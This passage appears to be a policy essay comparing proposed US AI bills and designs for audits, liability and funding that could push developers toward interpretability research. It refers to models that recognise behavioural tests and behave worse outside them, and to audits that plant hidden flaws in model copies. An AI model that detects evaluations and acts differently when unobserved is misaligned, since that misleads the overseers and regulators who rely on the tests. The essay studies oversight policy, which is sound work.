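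Suppose a verifier called Cedar approves Birch's model after behavioural tests, and people later discover that the model had recognised the tests and behaves worse outside them. Cedar could lose its business, so it would have a reason to pay for a reliable way to detect test recognition, even if Birch did not. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this system, praises the bill for not fixing a single testing method in law. Competition among verifiers could also weaken this incentive, because a developer may prefer one that is cheap and quick. Catastrophes are also rare, so a careless verifier might keep its licence for years before anything exposed its mistakes.

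The July bill would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fathom wanted the government to be able to act earlier, when a verifier first finds a gap in a company's safeguards. That would also help interpretability research, because its findings are usually early warnings and seldom prove that a disaster is imminent.

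Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely partly on independent verifiers. Schiff (2026) had earlier called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Requiring a licence gives the government more leverage than a power to intervene later, because the company can't sell the model until the licensing authority approves it. Whether the company would have to look inside the model depends on what evidence the authority accepts.

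The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. The government could limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

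The bill's liability rules may matter as much as its tests. Hashim and colleagues report that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If that amounts to strict liability, a duty to publish results would be less likely to discourage testing. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and evaluators would probably start with the behavioural tests they already have.

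| Proposal | Who tests | Power to block a model | Mention of model internals | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | Developer and an independent evaluator | Several options, including action by an agency or through the courts | Weights, as something to protect | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent verifiers | Yes; limited to imminent catastrophic risk in the July version | Weights, in the July rules on safety frameworks | Revised version from Rep. Lori Trahan |
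| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Approval required before release | None in the comparison by Hashim and colleagues | Put forward by Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, before release, plus emergency orders | None in the comparison by Hashim and colleagues | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The original FRONTIER Act, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's November revision would keep stronger state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined her. Under the revision, a state could try out a duty to explain, or a white-box audit, while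 federal law required neither.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, which improves the prospects for AI legislation, although the White House may resist it. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. State experience suggests that the strictest proposals will struggle. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS of laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A duty to use interpretability would go beyond what most companies do now.

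### One clause, written three ways

The wording of a single clause can decide whether a developer writes a paragraph or starts a research project. The clauses below are invented. The first is in the style of SB 53:

> A large frontier developer shall describe how it assesses whether a model could evade the developer's oversight.

Alder describes its behavioural tests and has complied. Now suppose the legislature adds a duty to explain:

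> For each assessment, the developer shall state how it knows that the model did not recognise the test. If it did not examine the model's internal computations, it shall explain why.

Alder's lawyers can deal with the second sentence in an afternoon, but its testers have to answer the first. The easiest credible way to do that is probably to run a published probe and rewrite the tasks that the model seems to have recognised. Alder assigns two engineers to this, and they learn something about its model but little that is new to other researchers. If the published probe doesn't work on Alder's model, the company has to either solve a small research problem or make an embarrassing disclosure.

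A second version relies on an auditor:

> The developer must enable an independent auditor to run tests of the auditor's choice on the model's activations and gradients, and must publish a response to the findings.

Alder has to build secure access, which is the largest expense. It hires a small interpretability team, because otherwise nobody at the company could tell whether an alarming result came from a real problem or a badly built probe. Some of the new research happens at the auditor, which can reuse its methods on other companies' models. A company with no interpretability staff would gain the most from this rule but also have the most trouble with it.

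The last version makes the release depend on a result:

> The developer shall not release the model until an independent evaluator has planted hidden flaws in ten copies of it and the developer's staff have found at least six, by any method.

Alder can't meet this requirement with an explanation or a meeting. It might pass without interpretability, since the best tools in the comparison of 56 models used only chat and text. If the evaluator made the flaws harder to find each year, Alder would have to keep improving its methods and would have a strong reason to try interpretability.

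This version gives the strongest incentive but also carries the most risk. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so Alder could become good at the exam without becoming good at detecting real deception. Training ten flawed copies of a very large model costs money, and a thief could do harm with a copy trained to deceive. The pass mark of six is also arbitrary. If a legislature set it too high, the exam would stop releases for reasons unrelated to safety, and if it set it too low, companies that miss many flaws would be certified. A regulator could adjust the mark more easily than a legislature could, and could try the exam for a year or two before any release depended on it.

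### Paying for the research

Governments could also support interpretability without requiring anything of developers. In 2023 Anthropic recommended grants and incentives for work at universities, non-profits and companies, but advised against requiring models to be interpretable. It argued that developers could not meet such a requirement and that nobody knew how to measure interpretability. It added that a future rule might require models above a certain level of ability to meet a standard for explainability, which could encourage companies to invest more in the research. Three years later, the measurement problem remains, although tests with planted flaws partly address it.

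An advantage of public funding over mandatory disclosure is that it can support researchers who have no product to protect. For a university team studying an open model, a worrying result is something to publish rather than a threat to sales. The team can also publish its code and its failures. But its methods may not work on the larger models that cause the most concern, and only the developers of those models can provide access to them.

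The Federation of American Scientists suggests several ways to pay for the research, including grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that meets its specification if someone develops one. A prize suits a problem with a checkable answer, such as detecting planted flaws that behavioural tests miss. A tax credit reaches more companies but needs a definition of interpretability, or developers will relabel ordinary testing to claim the credit. A 20% credit would reduce the cost of a $10 million interpretability project at Birch to $8 million. The government would pay the other $2 million even if Birch had already planned to do the work.

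The memo also recommends research agreements between federal agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups. Government specialists would look for weaknesses that matter to national security, and interpretability researchers would help fix them. This would give companies expertise they lack and researchers a concrete problem to work on. Much of the work might be secret, though, which would limit what the rest of the field could learn.

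Procurement rules would reward the developers themselves. FAS wants agencies that buy AI for high-stakes work to prefer systems that people can understand better, and suggests counting a lack of understanding as a cost. Suppose Birch offers a model for $10 million and Alder offers one for $9 million. If the agency adds $2 million to Alder's bid because nobody can explain how Alder's model reaches its answers, Birch wins. Unlike the bank's purchasing department, a large agency could employ specialists to judge a developer's claim to understand its model, but it would still need a fair way to set the $2 million figure. Until someone finds one, an agency could start by buying only from developers that let its specialists inspect the model's activations.
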